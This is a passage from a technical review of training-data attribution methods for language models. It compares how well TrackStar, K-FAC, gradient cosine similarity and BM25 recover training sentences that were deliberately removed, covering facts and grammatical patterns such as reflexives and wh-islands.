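They tested simple facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and kept only those supported by at least ten training sentences that mention both entities. They then removed these sentences, as well as sentences that mention only one of the entities, unless that entity was very common. Common Corpus supported only 601 of the benchmark's 7,731 facts, so they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Removing the sentences lowered accuracy on supported facts only from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent with Common Corpus and from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent with Wikipedia.

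### Which score finds the removed sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues compared TrackStar, K-FAC and GradSim, their name for a score that uses the identity matrix. They computed all three with Bergson, the library by Quirke and colleagues, and left out TrackStar's V term. Each score uses compressed gradients scaled to length one, so GradSim is a gradient cosine similarity, not a dot product. Because the scores differ only in their curvature estimate, the comparison tests curvature more cleanly than Chang and colleagues' experiment on C4.

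For each pair, they subtracted a training sentence's score for the incorrect sentence from its score for the correct one. This removes much of what the two sentences share, such as their topic. They then counted how many of the ten top-ranked training sentences contained the pattern. The searches covered samples of 5 million sentences and used only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. These are the results for 5.6 billion tokens, in per cent.

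| Pattern | Pairs | Identity (cosine) | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "There" with quantifiers | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Wh-islands | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns, scoring 9 to 18 points above the identity score. Both use the same normalisation, so this gain comes from curvature. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind, but precision on facts was at most 35 per cent on Common Corpus and 26 per cent on Wikipedia.

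On wh-islands, the identity score has more than twice TrackStar's precision, although Sindlinger and colleagues describe it as consistently the weakest. TrackStar's mixture may be responsible, because it suppresses whatever the queries have in common. For facts, that is mostly the wording of the prompt, but in a grammatical test it is the pattern being tested, so the mixture may suppress what the search is meant to find. Running TrackStar with training gradients only would test this, but Sindlinger and colleagues varied settings only for K-FAC and EK-FAC.

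Those variations show that the way K-FAC is combined with compression can matter more than the eigenvalue correction. K-FAC and EK-FAC rankings correlated at 0.97 or higher. But when Sindlinger and colleagues approximated the query gradients the way Grosse and colleagues had, instead of projecting the training gradients, the correlation with their other rankings was only 0.20 to 0.75. That check used just 16 pairs per pattern, and the different rankings didn't improve precision.

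The study used a single random seed, so some of the differences between the full and filtered models are probably due to chance. On Common Corpus, the filtered model lost 52 facts that the full model had learned, but gained 30 that the full model had not. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. Without "Warsaw", for example, the model may be more likely to choose "Prague" as the Czech capital. Random variation between runs could also explain the gains, and it would cause losses too. If the model lost some of the 52 facts by chance, removing the sentences did not cause those losses, and low precision on those facts is weak evidence about the scores.

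The choice of pairs also affects the results. When Sindlinger and colleagues adjusted the models' probabilities for sentence length, different pairs counted as learned. K-FAC's precision rose to 46.2 per cent on reflexives and fell to 27.5 per cent on negative polarity items, where only eight pairs remained. The order of the three scores stayed the same for every pattern.

BM25 found reflexives perfectly because words such as "himself" identify the pattern, and it matched the best attribution score on wh-islands. It did worse on the other two patterns and on facts. For facts, subtracting the incorrect sentence's score cancels the words the two sentences share, so BM25 searches only for the answer. Without the subtraction, its results improved substantially.

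The gradient scores work much better on reflexives and negative polarity items with the subtraction than when ranking by the correct sentence alone. Someone investigating a real output usually has no matching incorrect sentence, so precision in practice could be lower than in these results.

### What K-FAC retrieves instead

Many of the sentences counted as K-FAC's mistakes are still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns, which it needs for "The boy hurt himself". For negative polarity items, K-FAC retrieved some sentences with only a negation and others with only a polarity item. Removing the target pattern from the training data doesn't remove this indirect evidence, which may be why models trained on the filtered data still pass some of the tests.

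Indirect evidence is even more common for facts. In the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Other sentences expressed the same relation for a different pair, such as another country and its capital, or contained a phrase like "capital of" without either entity. Only sentences with both entities counted as correct, although the filter had also removed single mentions of less common entities. The low precision therefore partly reflects a strict definition of a correct result.

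About 22 per cent of the retrieved sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to normalisation. In a very short text, one mention of a city accounts for much of the gradient, and scaling the gradient to length one gives that mention a large weight. The dot product's bias towards long passages ruined its results on C4, and normalisation replaces that bias with a milder one towards short passages.

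### Curvature and overlap with text search

In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) measured how far influence rankings agree with BM25 rankings. They had six language models complete 100 prompts. For each completed text, they ranked 100,000 web documents, each cut to 300 tokens, by influence and by BM25, then counted the documents in the top 100 of both rankings.

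For OLMo2-1B, the overlap with BM25 was about 1 per cent for the gradient dot product and 11 per cent for EK-FAC, with a diagonal curvature estimate in between. Two unrelated rankings would share 0.1 per cent. Using curvature therefore moves documents that share words with the query towards the top, which agrees with what Grosse and colleagues saw in their top-ranked passages.

Anders and colleagues' experiment measures agreement rather than accuracy, though they treat EK-FAC as the better estimate of influence. Agreement with BM25 isn't a reliable sign of accuracy either, since the passages BM25 retrieved had less than half the effect of TrackStar's on Chang and colleagues' model. The rankings also used the absolute value of each score, so a document could rank highly for making the text less likely.

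The comparison also leaves out gradient cosine similarity. The dot product's 1 per cent may be due to a few documents with large gradients that rank highly for many prompts. If so, normalising the gradients could by itself close much of the gap with EK-FAC.
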